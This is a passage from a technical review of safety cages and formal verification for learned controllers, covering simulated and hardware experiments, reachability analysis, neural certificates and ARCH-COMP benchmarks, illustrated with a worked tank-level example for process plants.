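In simulations of several small systems, safety cages have eliminated all recorded violations, though they usually made control slower or more cautious. There is less evidence from real equipment, and none of the experiments described here ran on a chemical process. A cage can fail if its plant model is wrong, if it shares a faulty sensor with the controller, if it computes too slowly, or if nobody specified a limit it needed to enforce. It can also interrupt safe operation, and an emergency stop may be dangerous in a reactor even though it would protect a car.

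### Simulated vehicles and balancing tasks

In 2019, Kuutti and colleagues published an early measurement of how well safety cages work. They trained two networks to follow another car by imitating the simulator's driver program. One had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The other had a single layer of 10, because they wanted a weak controller that would need the cage to intervene. The training data contained no emergency braking, but in the tests the car ahead braked hard about once an hour.

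Without a cage, the weak network caused six collisions in ten hours of simulated driving. It typically began to slow down, then accelerated into the car ahead. With the cage, it had no collisions in ten hours, and the cage changed 360 commands, or 14.4 s of driving in total. The larger network had no collisions, and the cage never intervened. These results are encouraging, but each ten-hour test contained only about ten emergencies.

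Shi and colleagues ran a broader test of Aegis and VRL, the two program-based shields described earlier, on eight simulated systems. Each network controlled its system for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. An average of 79 runs in 1,000 broke a safety limit without a shield, and none did with either shield. The table shows results for four systems and the average for all eight.

| System | Unsafe runs per 1,000, no shield | Interventions, VRL | Interventions, Aegis |
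|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 296 | 232 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 211 | 120 |
| Pole on a cart, smaller network | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| Line of four cars | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| Average of all eight | 79 | 473 | 313 |

On average, Aegis changed about one command in 16,000. Interventions can far outnumber the failures that would occur without a shield. With the pole on a cart, 47 runs failed without a shield, but Aegis intervened 1,133 times. Some of those interventions were unnecessary, and others were needed only because an earlier intervention had led the system into new danger.

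In these tests, Aegis added an average of 1.28 s of computing time and VRL added 2.76 s. Aegis also slowed control, which was a larger drawback. The networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to bring their systems to a steady state, but with Aegis they took 23.6, almost as many as the shield's simple linear controller took alone (25.1). In a plant, slower settling can produce more off-specification product after every disturbance.

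### Comparisons between cage designs

Most comparisons of cage designs on a common task come from researchers who are proposing one of the designs. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds increasing noise to the commands of a conventional controller on simple simulated systems. Without noise, the controller stays within its limits unaided, and its violations become more severe as the noise grows. Only the paper's own filter has no violations in any condition. However, random noise is a fairly mild test because it seldom produces the long runs of errors that learned controllers are prone to.

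*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two filters on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with more than 40 measurements. One filter uses a learned estimate of how dangerous each state is. It greatly reduced violations but has no formal guarantee. The other uses simulation to check whether the robot, a small car, can still reach a safe stop, and it had no violations. Calculating the exact set of safe states was impractical because the standard method does not scale beyond six continuous variables. Many process units have more variables than that, so their engineers face a similar choice between an approximate filter and one that depends on a known safe state.

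*FAITH* (2026) also uses a learned filter. In one of its tests, the safety rate without a filter was 21.53%. In two environments, controllers trained with a fixed copy of the filter reached safety rates of 99.98% and 100%. These figures come from different comparisons, so the gap between them does not measure the filter's effect.

### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on real hardware. On their rotary pendulum, a network with 769 parameters kept the rod upright until someone pushed it. The network's response drove the pendulum towards instability, so the monitor switched to a linear backup controller. The network resumed control once the rod was nearly upright again.

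The researchers' rover drove along a corridor about 20 m long with three safety zones in front of it and to its sides. The cage limited its speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and stopped it in the innermost. When the researchers commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, the cage slowed it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in its path, the cage triggered a stop within one 100 ms sensor cycle. In a simulated cyber-attack that doubled the network's output, the cage reduced the speed in the bends and the rover still reached the end.

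Nesti and colleagues recorded no missed obstacles and no needless stops on the rover. They do not report the number of runs, and they made no comparison runs without the cage. The tests therefore show that the switching works on real machines but do not provide a failure rate. Three of the seven authors have financial ties to the company that makes the software separating the network from the safety functions.

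### Checking a neural certificate during operation

The barrier function in a cage can be a neural network, called a neural certificate. It guarantees safety only if it satisfies the barrier conditions everywhere, and proving this in advance may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead checks only the states that the system could reach soon.

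The example is a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying inside a safe region. Every 0.1 s, the monitor uses the satellite's equations and thrust limits to calculate which states it could reach within a set lookahead time. If any of those states is unsafe, the monitor checks the barrier conditions along the nearby edge of the certified region and calls for a fail-safe action if they do not hold.

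An offline tool proved two small certificates correct and found a larger one faulty. It produced no result within two hours for a fourth, which had eight layers of 16 neurons. The runtime check averaged less than 16 ms per step in every configuration. For the faulty certificate, it flagged 5 of 323 simulated flights when checking 4 s ahead, and 181 when checking 20 s ahead. A flag means the certificate might not hold somewhere the satellite could go, and many flagged flights may have been harmless. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the monitor can find faults in a certificate, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

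### A robot arm beside a worker

*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a test closer to factory work, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS carried out for the manufacturer Hitachi. A simulated robot arm, trained by reinforcement learning, had to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered its workspace in different ways. The researchers put several protective measures around the learned component and ran 10,000 scenarios.

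Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them increased it more than any single measure did. The cage also interrupted some scenarios that the robot would have completed safely, a loss of productivity that Fraunhofer IKS calls acceptable. The published account gives no rates, so a plant engineer cannot tell how often scenarios still ended unsafely.

### Misses and false alarms

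The violation counts above are for output cages. Evaluating an input cage, which looks for unfamiliar data, also requires measuring the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses and the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Nesti and colleagues leave input cages to future work.

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that the monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the familiar ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Operators who see more than ten false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore all of the monitor's alarms.

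A miss rate also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar data used in the test. A monitor that flags a new feedstock may miss a fouled heat exchanger. A plant can get a rough estimate of its monitor's miss rate by leaving some known conditions, such as start-ups or one summer's operation, out of the training data and counting how many of those readings the monitor flags.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the monitor. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu), a 2022 case study by NASA and Boeing, simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway while a network used a camera to estimate its distance from the centreline. The study varied the starting position and heading, and counted the runs in which the aircraft stayed within a threshold distance of the line. Almost no runs passed with a threshold of 30 feet, and about half passed with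 40 feet. Every run passed with a large enough threshold, but the aircraft could then leave the runway without triggering the monitor.

### A wrong plant model

Most output cages predict what the plant will do next, so an error in the model can make a dangerous command look safe. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk. Shi and colleagues' method estimates a linear model of each system, and the average error of those models was about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the shields were tested with almost perfect models of the simulators. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not suit plants that a linear model describes badly.

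Nesti and colleagues tested model error more directly by sampling states on the edge of the region from which the pendulum's backup should be able to recover, while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered from every sampled state, although this cannot rule out failures between the samples. A 5% allowance may also be far too small for a process plant, where fouling can slowly remove much of a heat exchanger's capacity.

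The usual remedy is a safety margin. If scale in the tank's valve cut the real outflow by 10%, the one-step cage would let the level settle 1.7 cm above its limit at full inflow, and an engineer could prevent this by setting the cage's limit 2 cm lower. But a margin only covers errors of the kind and size the engineer anticipated, and 2 cm would be useless against an unsuspected 60 s delay. Wide margins also reduce production. Engineers can instead update the model from recent plant data, but they must then keep faulty measurements from corrupting it.

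### A shared faulty sensor

Nesti and colleagues' rover measures distance with a laser scanner, and both the network and the cage use its readings. If the scanner overestimated the distance to a wall, the network would keep driving and the cage would not intervene. The researchers carefully isolated the cage's software from the network, but this does not protect against faults in a sensor that both use. They excluded sensor faults from their work and recommend a separate module to detect them.

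A second sensor helps, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as a float in a tank that already has a pressure gauge. In He and colleagues' design, the monitor can receive redundant sensor readings and pilot input, which would help when dirt or an insect is on the camera lens, one of the faults they consider.

Two sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply, a blocked pipe connection or a calibration mistake. When their readings differ, it is usually safer for the cage to act on the reading that indicates greater danger, but then a fault in either sensor can interrupt production.

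### Late computation

A safety cage must make the right decision and act on it before the plant crosses the limit. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles of sending data to the network and receiving its command. The slowest took 3.98 ms, just within the 4 ms control period. The backup takes over when a command is late, so a slow network is not a problem in itself, but the monitor and backup must still finish on time.

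In principle, the pendulum's monitor should predict the next state, because a single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. To meet the tight schedule, the researchers left this prediction out and relied instead on their cautious estimate of the recoverable region. They report that this failure never occurred in their experiments.

Henzinger and colleagues' guarantee requires every check to finish within one observation interval. Checks take less than 16 ms on average, well below the 100 ms available, but an occasional check could still take too long. Checks are also slower near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor must examine more of the certificate and the satellite has the least time to react. Running several checks in parallel helps if the computing time is predictable, but it needs more hardware.

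Many process controllers act every few seconds or minutes, so they have much more time per step than a pendulum controller. A predictive filter could still be too slow if it has to search a large plant model at every step.

### A limit that nobody wrote down

A cage enforces only the limits its designers give it. Kuutti and colleagues' cage prevents collisions with the car in front but would do nothing if a network steered off the road. A cage for the tank could keep the level within its limits while the outflow flooded the equipment downstream.

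Some safety cages can't represent every known limit. Aegis and VRL both need the safe region to be a single piece without holes. A large compressor may be safe below one speed and above another, but vibrate destructively in between. Neither cage could represent this limit directly, so the engineer would need a different cage or a separate control sequence for crossing the unsafe speeds.

The main remedy is a systematic search for hazards before anyone designs the cage. Fraunhofer IKS started from a list of generic risks of AI components, assessed how each could affect the robot, and chose protective measures accordingly. Process engineers can add hazard studies and the plant's incident records. These methods depend on what the participants know and on what has already gone wrong. A learned controller may reach an operating condition that no operator has tried and that the incident records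 therefore don't cover.

### Needless interventions

Needless interventions reduce production, and operators who see too many may switch the cage off, so designers are tempted to make it less sensitive. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because wider ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. They accepted small zones because the network normally drove at no more than 1 m/s, but these zones may be too small for a faster network.

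Aegis's threshold is set by a search that simulates the system with different values, penalises violations, and favours a high share of necessary interventions. When Shi and colleagues used random thresholds instead, interventions rose from 313 to 642 and unsafe runs from 0 to 117 per 1,000. Only 79 runs were unsafe without any shield, so some interventions apparently caused violations. A badly adjusted cage can therefore be more dangerous than none, even with a verified backup controller.

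Another remedy is to wait before reacting. One of He and colleagues' rules raises an alarm only if a large heading error lasts about ten seconds, so a brief error in the network's output does not trigger it. The delay is reasonable if the plant can tolerate ten seconds of bad control. But it leaves less time for recovery, which may require a wider margin and bring back some of the needless interventions.

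### A controller that leans on the cage

A controller that trains with a cage may learn to depend on it. If the reward is based only on what happens after the cage corrects a command, the controller is not penalized for unsafe commands. A controller rewarded for a high level in the tank could keep the valve shut and rely on the cage to prevent an overflow. It would have an excellent record while the cage worked, but the tank could overflow if the cage failed.

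The available evidence does not show that this always happens. In *FAITH*, controllers trained through the filter earned a higher reward than one trained without it, which also tended to propose more unsafe actions. Training with a cage can therefore teach a controller to avoid the cage's limits, at least with that method.

Kuutti and colleagues used the cage's corrections as extra training examples for their weak network. In a further ten hours of driving, interventions fell from 360 to 198, again without a collision. The network had therefore learned only partly from the corrections. Because the corrections apply only the minimum safe braking, the network may not learn the best response from them. The researchers did not test the retrained network without the cage, so its own safety is unknown.

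Engineers can also subtract a penalty from the reward each time the cage intervenes, though a large penalty may keep the controller away from profitable conditions near a limit. Whichever method they use, they should run the trained controller in simulation with the cage switched off and count the violations. Otherwise they cannot tell how much of the safety record is due to the controller rather than the cage.

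### When stopping is dangerous

The filter with no violations in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* can guarantee safety because a stationary car is safe. Nesti and colleagues' rover also relies on being safe when stationary, as it stops and waits until a person allows the network to resume. A reactor that generates heat may have no equivalent safe state, because the reaction can continue after the feed stops.

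The pendulum in Nesti et al. is a better comparison for such a plant. It falls if the motor stops, so its backup has to keep controlling it. A reactor's backup might reduce the feed in steps while maintaining the cooling, until the reactor reaches a state it can hold. He et al. similarly allow for several fallbacks, from a simple substitute for the network to a full stop and a call to a remote operator.

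Engineers have to show separately that the plant can reach a holding state from every state in which the cage might intervene, and how long the plant can stay there. A holding state that depends on cooling water or electricity may be unavailable in the emergency that makes it necessary, so the plant still needs its interlocks and relief devices.

### Who verifies the cage?

In all of these experiments, the researchers who designed the cage also tested it. This is normal in research, but designers are likely to test for the failures they already had in mind, so an operator should want somebody else to examine the assumptions.

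Verifying a safety cage should be easier than verifying the learned controller because a cage can be much smaller. Kuutti and colleagues argue that their cage has rules engineers can understand, so engineers can apply conventional safety methods to it. The Aegis shield for the quadcopter has two coefficients and a threshold, while the network it supervises has about 400,000 neurons. Building a shield took an average of 112 s across the eight systems, and the time hardly grew with the size of the network.

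Shi and colleagues verify the linear backup by calculating the set of all starting states from which it will always stay within the limits. If the set leaves out any permitted starting states, the algorithm uses them as counterexamples to adjust the backup, then calculates the set again. A simple backup is easier to verify, but it can still be unsafe. When the researchers used a standard linear controller without verifying and adjusting it this way, 43 runs in 1,000 became unsafe.

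A safety cage is harder to verify when it contains a neural network. Henzinger and colleagues' offline tool could not determine within two hours whether a certificate with only 128 hidden neurons was valid, and a larger certificate turned out to be wrong. Verification also depends on the software the cage runs on. The pendulum's safety functions run on a small real-time operating system, but the rover's run on a reduced version of Linux with a large robotics package, which Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Anyone verifying the rover's cage would have to consider that software as well as the three speed zones.

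Engineers can test a cage without waiting for the learned controller to make a mistake, as Nesti and colleagues did when they sent the rover towards a wall. In a plant, they can replace the controller with a program that sends the worst possible commands, first in simulation and then, where the process allows, on the real equipment with a harmless material such as water. They should repeat the test with a stuck sensor, a slow valve and a delayed message, because a cage that handles bad commands may still fail when its information is wrong.

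## Can a learned controller be proved safe before it runs?

Engineers can prove that a small learned controller will keep a plant within stated limits if they have equations that describe the plant. Such a proof covers every starting state and disturbance in a chosen range, including those a tester would not think to try. In the main public comparison of proof tools, the largest plant has 12 state variables and most proofs cover a few seconds of operation. The proofs also apply only to the equations, and the real plant may behave differently.

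### What a proof covers

A proof needs a property, a set of starting states, a model of the plant with its disturbances, and a time horizon. For the tank with the prompt valve, the property is that the level stays at or below 3.0 m. The starting states are all levels from empty to 3.0 m, the model is the tank equation with an inflow between 0.01 and 0.03, and the horizon is unlimited. An engineer who changes any of these has to redo the proof.

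The learned controller opens the valve to u = 0.02(h − 1.5) once the level is above 1.5 m. Substituting this into the tank equation gives

h(next) = h + 5w − 0.1(h − 1.5) = 0.9h + 0.15 + 5w

The right-hand side is largest at the highest level and inflow, where it equals 2.7 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 3.0 m. Below 1.5 m the valve is shut, and the level can rise by at most 0.15 m in one step, which leaves it far from the limit. Every level up to 3.0 m therefore leads to another level up to 3.0 m at the next step, and so at all later steps. The levels from 0 to 3.0 m form an invariant set for the tank under this controller.

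Nobody can do this substitution by hand for a network with hundreds of neurons, so engineers use software that does it approximately.

### Reachability analysis and over-approximation

Some safety cages use reachability analysis to look a short way ahead from the plant's current state. An offline proof starts with the whole set of initial states and passes it through the controller and the plant model, step by step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the safety property holds for the number of steps computed.

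The exact sets usually cannot be computed. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that computing them is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set stays within the limit, so does the modelled plant. If it crosses the limit, the plant may be unsafe or the approximation may be too coarse.

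Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute such a set, and the tank shows how it can raise a false alarm. Take levels from 2.9 to 3.0 m. The outflow then lies between 0.028 and 0.030. Interval arithmetic combines the highest level, the highest inflow and the lowest outflow:

3.0 + 5(0.03 − 0.028) = 3.01 m

This is above the limit, although the formula 0.9h + 0.15 + 5w shows that the level cannot pass 3.0 m. The error arises because the method combines a level of 3.0 m with an outflow of 0.028, which occurs only at 2.9 m. It treats each appearance of a variable in a calculation as a separate variable. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem.

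Even a one-centimetre error feeds into the next step. The table shows the tank's level at each step, for a starting level between 2.4 and 2.6 m.

| Time | Highest level, interval arithmetic (m) | Highest level, link between level and outflow kept (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| 20 s | 2.726 | 2.676 |
| 40 s | 2.878 | 2.738 |
| 60 s | 3.063 | 2.787 |

Interval arithmetic ignores the link between the level and the controller's action, so the range of possible levels grows by 10% per step, in addition to the real effect of the inflow. If the calculation keeps this link, the existing range shrinks by 10% per step because the controller brings high and low levels closer together. A proof tool for closed loops therefore has to preserve as many of these links as is computationally practical. Some tools describe the reachable states with polynomials plus a small error interval, and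 others use geometric shapes that record how the variables move together.

### Bounding a neural network

Bound propagation can preserve these links inside a network. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. The tank's controller contains one such neuron, with z = h − 1.5.

If z is always positive or always negative over the range in question, the neuron acts as a straight line and the tool needs no approximation. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number r, the tool encloses the bent function between two straight lines:

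αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l), for any α from 0 to 1

For tank levels from 1.0 to 2.0 m, z runs from −0.5 to 0.5. With α = 0, the lower line gives zero outflow, and the bound on the next level is 2.15 m. With α = 1, the bound is 0.9h + 0.3, which is at most 2.10 m, the true maximum.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used tool applies linear bounds to a whole control loop. The engineer writes the network, the plant equations and the property as a single calculation. The tool works backwards from the result, replacing each nonlinear function with lines that bound it, until it has one linear bound in terms of the starting state. One line of arithmetic then gives the worst case of that bound over a box of starting states. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary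 network training, and the tool can adjust values such as α to tighten the bound.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, since straight lines fit better over a short range. It can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. In the tank example, splitting the levels from 2.9 to 3.0 m into two slices lowers the interval arithmetic bound from 3.01 to 3.005 m, and ten slices lower it to 3.001 m. The bound never reaches 3.0 m, because the true maximum lies exactly on the limit. A property that holds with some margin is much easier to prove.

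Cutting also takes more computation as variables are added, because halving the range of every variable produces two boxes with one variable and 4,096 with 12. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore usually cuts the variable that most affects the bound, and it returns an inconclusive result if it reaches its time limit.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers the plant's behavior for a fixed number of steps. A certificate can cover unlimited time because it is a function whose value changes in a known direction at every step.

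A Lyapunov certificate, V, shows that the plant returns to its resting point. Li and colleagues give the conditions for a controller that acts at fixed intervals. V must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and for some κ between 0 and 1 it must satisfy

V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V

at every state in a set that the plant never leaves. With a steady inflow of 0.02, the tank rests at 2.5 m. Let V be the distance of the level from 2.5 m. The tank formula gives h(next) − 2.5 = 0.9(h − 2.5), so V shrinks by 10% at each step and κ is 0.1. A level of 3.0 m falls to 2.95 m and then to 2.905 m.

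The same certificate proves stability from a starting level of 3.4 m, which is already above the tank's limit. Stability therefore does not guarantee safety, and the engineer has to restrict the certificate to levels between 2.0 and 3.0 m to prove both.

A barrier certificate deals with safety directly. It uses the same function B as a barrier cage, but here the tool checks that the learned controller's own commands already satisfy the barrier condition. With B again the tank's headroom, 3.0 − h, the controller leaves, even at full inflow,

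B(next) ≥ 3.0 − (0.9h + 0.3) = 0.9B

The condition holds with γ = 0.1 at every level above 1.5 m, and a similar calculation covers the levels below. If the tank equation is right, a barrier cage set to γ = 0.1 or higher would never correct this controller.

In larger plants, V or B is often a second neural network, and the tool has to check the certificate and the controller together. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes of states, but the set on which a certificate holds is usually curved. Requiring V to shrink everywhere in a surrounding box can therefore fail in the corners even when the certificate is valid. Li and colleagues instead require that, for each state in the box, either V is at or above a chosen value ρ, which puts the state outside the certified set, or V shrinks sufficiently and the next state is still in the box.

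For controllers that act continuously, the proof changes in two ways. It leaves out a small region around the resting point, where V is almost zero and the condition is hard to check. It must also show that the plant does not move outwards wherever the certified set touches the edge of the box.

### Counterexamples and retraining

An engineer cannot tell from a bound of 3.01 m alone whether the controller is at fault. If a second controller starts to open the valve at 1.6 m instead of 1.5 m, its outflow at 3.0 m and full inflow is 0.028, and the level really does rise to 3.01 m. Testing both controllers in that one case shows that the first controller's alarm is false and the second controller's failure is real. Alpha-beta-CROWN searches for such a counterexample before it attempts a proof, and again in the smaller boxes as it cuts them.

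Engineers can use counterexamples to repair the controller. They train it, use the tool to search for a state that violates the property, add that state to the training data, and train again. The loop ends when the tool finds a proof, which is not guaranteed. For the second tank controller, adding the state "3.0 m at full inflow" would push the opening level down towards 1.5 m. Li and colleagues warn that this method often needs a specially chosen starting network, and that the final controller may still be hard to verify.

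Certified training puts the tool's bound into the training itself. Suppose the property is that some quantity g must be positive, and that the tool calculates a guaranteed lower bound on g for each box of states. The training then minimises

average over all boxes of max(0, −lower bound)

When this reaches zero, the property holds at every state in every box. If the bound for a box stays at or below zero, the box is split into smaller ones. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, a controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

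Harapanahalli and colleagues use certified training to prove contraction, which means that any two runs of the plant draw closer together at a guaranteed rate. The tank contracts above 1.5 m, where the difference in level between two runs with the same inflow shrinks by 10% at each step. They trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The controller and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and training took 644 s on a desktop computer. The certified region spans 20 m in each direction, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, and tilts of up to 22.5°.

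They also had to work around the dependency problem. In one of their examples, two algebraically equal expressions give bounds of −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0. The proof requires a value that is never positive, so it succeeds only with the second expression.

However, the researchers did not prove that the quadrotor stays inside the certified region, and the guarantee no longer holds if it leaves. The controller brought back some simulated flights that left the region, but this recovery was only tested, not proved. The method also doesn't limit the size of the commands, although every real valve and motor has a limit. A plant engineer would need both a proof that the system stays inside the region and a limit on the commands before treating the certificate as a proof of safety.

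### Verification-guided repair

Retraining changes the whole controller, so it may introduce new failures while removing old ones. Blocking only the last command before a failure may come too late, as in the rate-limited tank at 2.9 m with the valve shut. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, addresses both problems.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the plant states into a finite number of cells and give one command in each cell. The method runs as follows:

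1. It pushes the set of reachable states forward one step at a time, until some part of the set may become unsafe.
2. It looks for a different command at that point from which the plant can continue safely.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the plant safe for one step longer.
4. It combines the changes needed for all the failures found so far, since two failures may call for different commands in the same cell.
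5. It patches those cells and resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step that the patch affects.

The controller is certified when the over-approximated set avoids all unsafe states up to the chosen horizon. If the states reachable at one step include all those reachable at the next, the certificate holds for unlimited time. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes, though it may not produce a repair. They report repairing unsafe controllers on three simulated tasks: following a car, docking a spacecraft and driving a car in two dimensions.

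The limitation to cells is less severe than it sounds, because the controllers in these tests learn by the same gradient methods as ordinary networks and still convert exactly into a circuit of lookup tables. The patch changes particular entries in those tables and leaves the commands in all other cells unchanged. That would suit a plant whose operator already has evidence about the original controller, although a patch also changes which states the plant visits afterwards.

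### What the tools can handle

The ARCH-COMP workshop runs an annual "friendly competition" in which researchers apply their tools to the same closed loops on the same computer. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | Result |
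|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car that brakes | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | All four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Steering a simple car to a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Three tools, 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min, JuliaReach inconclusive |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s, JuliaReach failed |
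| The same robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | All four tools, 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Unsolved |

A system with fewer state variables is not always easier to verify. The quadrotor has 12 and the docking spacecraft has only four, yet nobody has solved the docking benchmark in full. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety property, which sets a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target and so makes the unsafe region curved. Simulated runs of the spacecraft look stable, but CORA's over-approximation grows until it is useless. The over-approximation from interval arithmetic grew in the same way for the tank.

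The two robot rows differ only in how the researchers trained the network. Training on whole sets of states, a relative of certified training, cut CORA's time from 412 s to about 2 s. An operator who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training, since the same task can produce a network that is easy or nearly impossible to verify.

Some successful proofs cover only a small fraction of the original set of starting states. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only after the researchers shrank the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% of the original set. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor correct only when the ranges of six variables, its starting positions and speeds, were a hundredth as wide, which left one part in a trillion. Anyone who reads "verified" in a supplier's document should also ask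 which starting states the proof covers.

Progress from year to year has been modest. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, and none solved the docking problem then either. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved nearly the same cases as before. The most notable gain was in the speed of JuliaReach, which took 14 minutes instead of 40 for a double pendulum after a rewrite of its software libraries. No controller in either year had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

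### From benchmarks to a process plant

The 12 benchmarks are vehicles, aircraft, a spacecraft, robots and small mechanical systems, and none is a process plant. Some features of process plants would make proofs easier. Their limits are often single numbers, such as a maximum level or temperature, which are simpler than the spacecraft's speed limit. The plants also change slowly, which helps because the number of control steps matters more to a tool than the number of seconds. Fifty steps cover five seconds for the quadrotor but would cover more than eight minutes for the tank.

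Even so, a plant may run for months between shutdowns, so its operator needs an invariant set or a certificate that holds for unlimited time. The size of the model is the bigger obstacle. A distillation column can have a temperature and several concentrations on each of dozens of trays, which gives far more than 12 state variables. Engineers could simplify the model, but then they would have to bound the error this introduces. A proof for one loop or vessel, with assumed limits on what flows in from its neighbours, is a more realistic first target.

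The controller also has to run on real equipment, which in many plants is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, calculates and sets its outputs. The ARCH-COMP tools analyse a network file and a set of equations, not the program on a PLC. An engineer must show separately that the installed program computes the same function, despite rounding, and finishes within the assumed cycle time. Lookup-table controllers like those of Kresse and colleagues make this easier, because the circuit on the device can be exactly the one the tool checked.

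### Does a proof about a model apply to the plant?

Critics object that such proofs apply to the model and not the plant. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, the tools reached different results because they modelled the controller differently. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range in time, while immrax found a case in which the same network fails. The first three tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 s, and immrax modelled it as updating continuously. Each result can be correct for its own model, but finding out which model applies requires checking the equipment.

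If scale buildup cuts the valve's outflow by 10%, the learned controller lets the tank's level settle at 3.17 m under sustained full inflow, above the proved limit of 3.0 m. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on an equation that no longer describes the tank.

The usual reply is to include the error in the proof. Li and colleagues give a condition for plants with bounded disturbances, and an engineer can treat model error as one of them. At each step, the certificate must satisfy

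V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V + d

where d is the most that the disturbance can add. V then never rises above ρ, provided it starts there and d/κ is no more than ρ. For the tank, V is the distance from 2.5 m, κ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5 m. The varying inflow adds up to 0.05 m per step, so d/κ is exactly 0.5 m and the proof succeeds with nothing to spare. A 10% loss of outflow adds up to another 0.015 m. Now d/κ is 0.65 m, and the proof fails, as it should.

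The engineer can then change the controller. If the valve starts to open at 1.3 m instead of 1.5 m, the next level with the scaled valve is

h(next) = 0.91h + 0.117 + 5w

which is at most 2.997 m. The property now holds for any loss of outflow up to 10%. The price is a lower level in normal operation: with a clean valve and an inflow of 0.02, the tank settles at 2.3 m instead of 2.5 m.

This reply is sound within the bound, but somebody has to justify the 10%. The figure can come from flow tests on the valve, maintenance records or the manufacturer's data, none of which is a proof. With a loss of 15%, the new controller would also let the tank pass its limit. Some errors concern the model's structure rather than the size of a loss. For the valve with the 60 s delay, the engineer has to add the six commands in transit to the model and prove the property again, with seven state variables instead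 of one.

An operator can at least check the assumed bound while the plant runs. If the inflow is metered, the control computer can use the tank equation to predict the next level and compare it with the measured level. If the measured level is repeatedly higher than a 10% loss of outflow could explain, the proof no longer applies, and the backup controller can take over while someone inspects the valve.

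## How are failing cases generated automatically?

A test generator runs the learned controller on a simulated plant, measures how close the run came to breaking a requirement, and uses that measurement to choose the next disturbance. It stops when a run breaks the requirement or when it reaches its simulation limit. Engineers call this search falsification. It needs only a simulator, not equations that a proof tool can process, so it can handle plants with far more than 12 state variables. A failing run shows that the simulated closed loop has a fault. If the search finds no failure, the controller may be safe, or the search may have missed a failing case.

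### The parts of a test generator

A test generator has four parts: a description of the disturbances, a simulator, a requirement and a search method. A disturbance such as an inflow can change at any moment, so there are infinitely many possible tests. Engineers therefore describe it with a few numbers, such as one inflow value per minute, and give each number a range. The generator simulates a run with one set of numbers and checks the record of that run against the requirement to decide whether the test passed. The search method then picks the next set of numbers.

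In a car benchmark from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), for example, each test is a list of ten numbers. Seven describe the throttle over 50 seconds and three describe the brake. The simulator returns the car's speed, engine speed and gear. The car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

The description also limits which failures the search can find. If the description sets only one inflow value per minute, the generator cannot produce a surge that lasts ten seconds.

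### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

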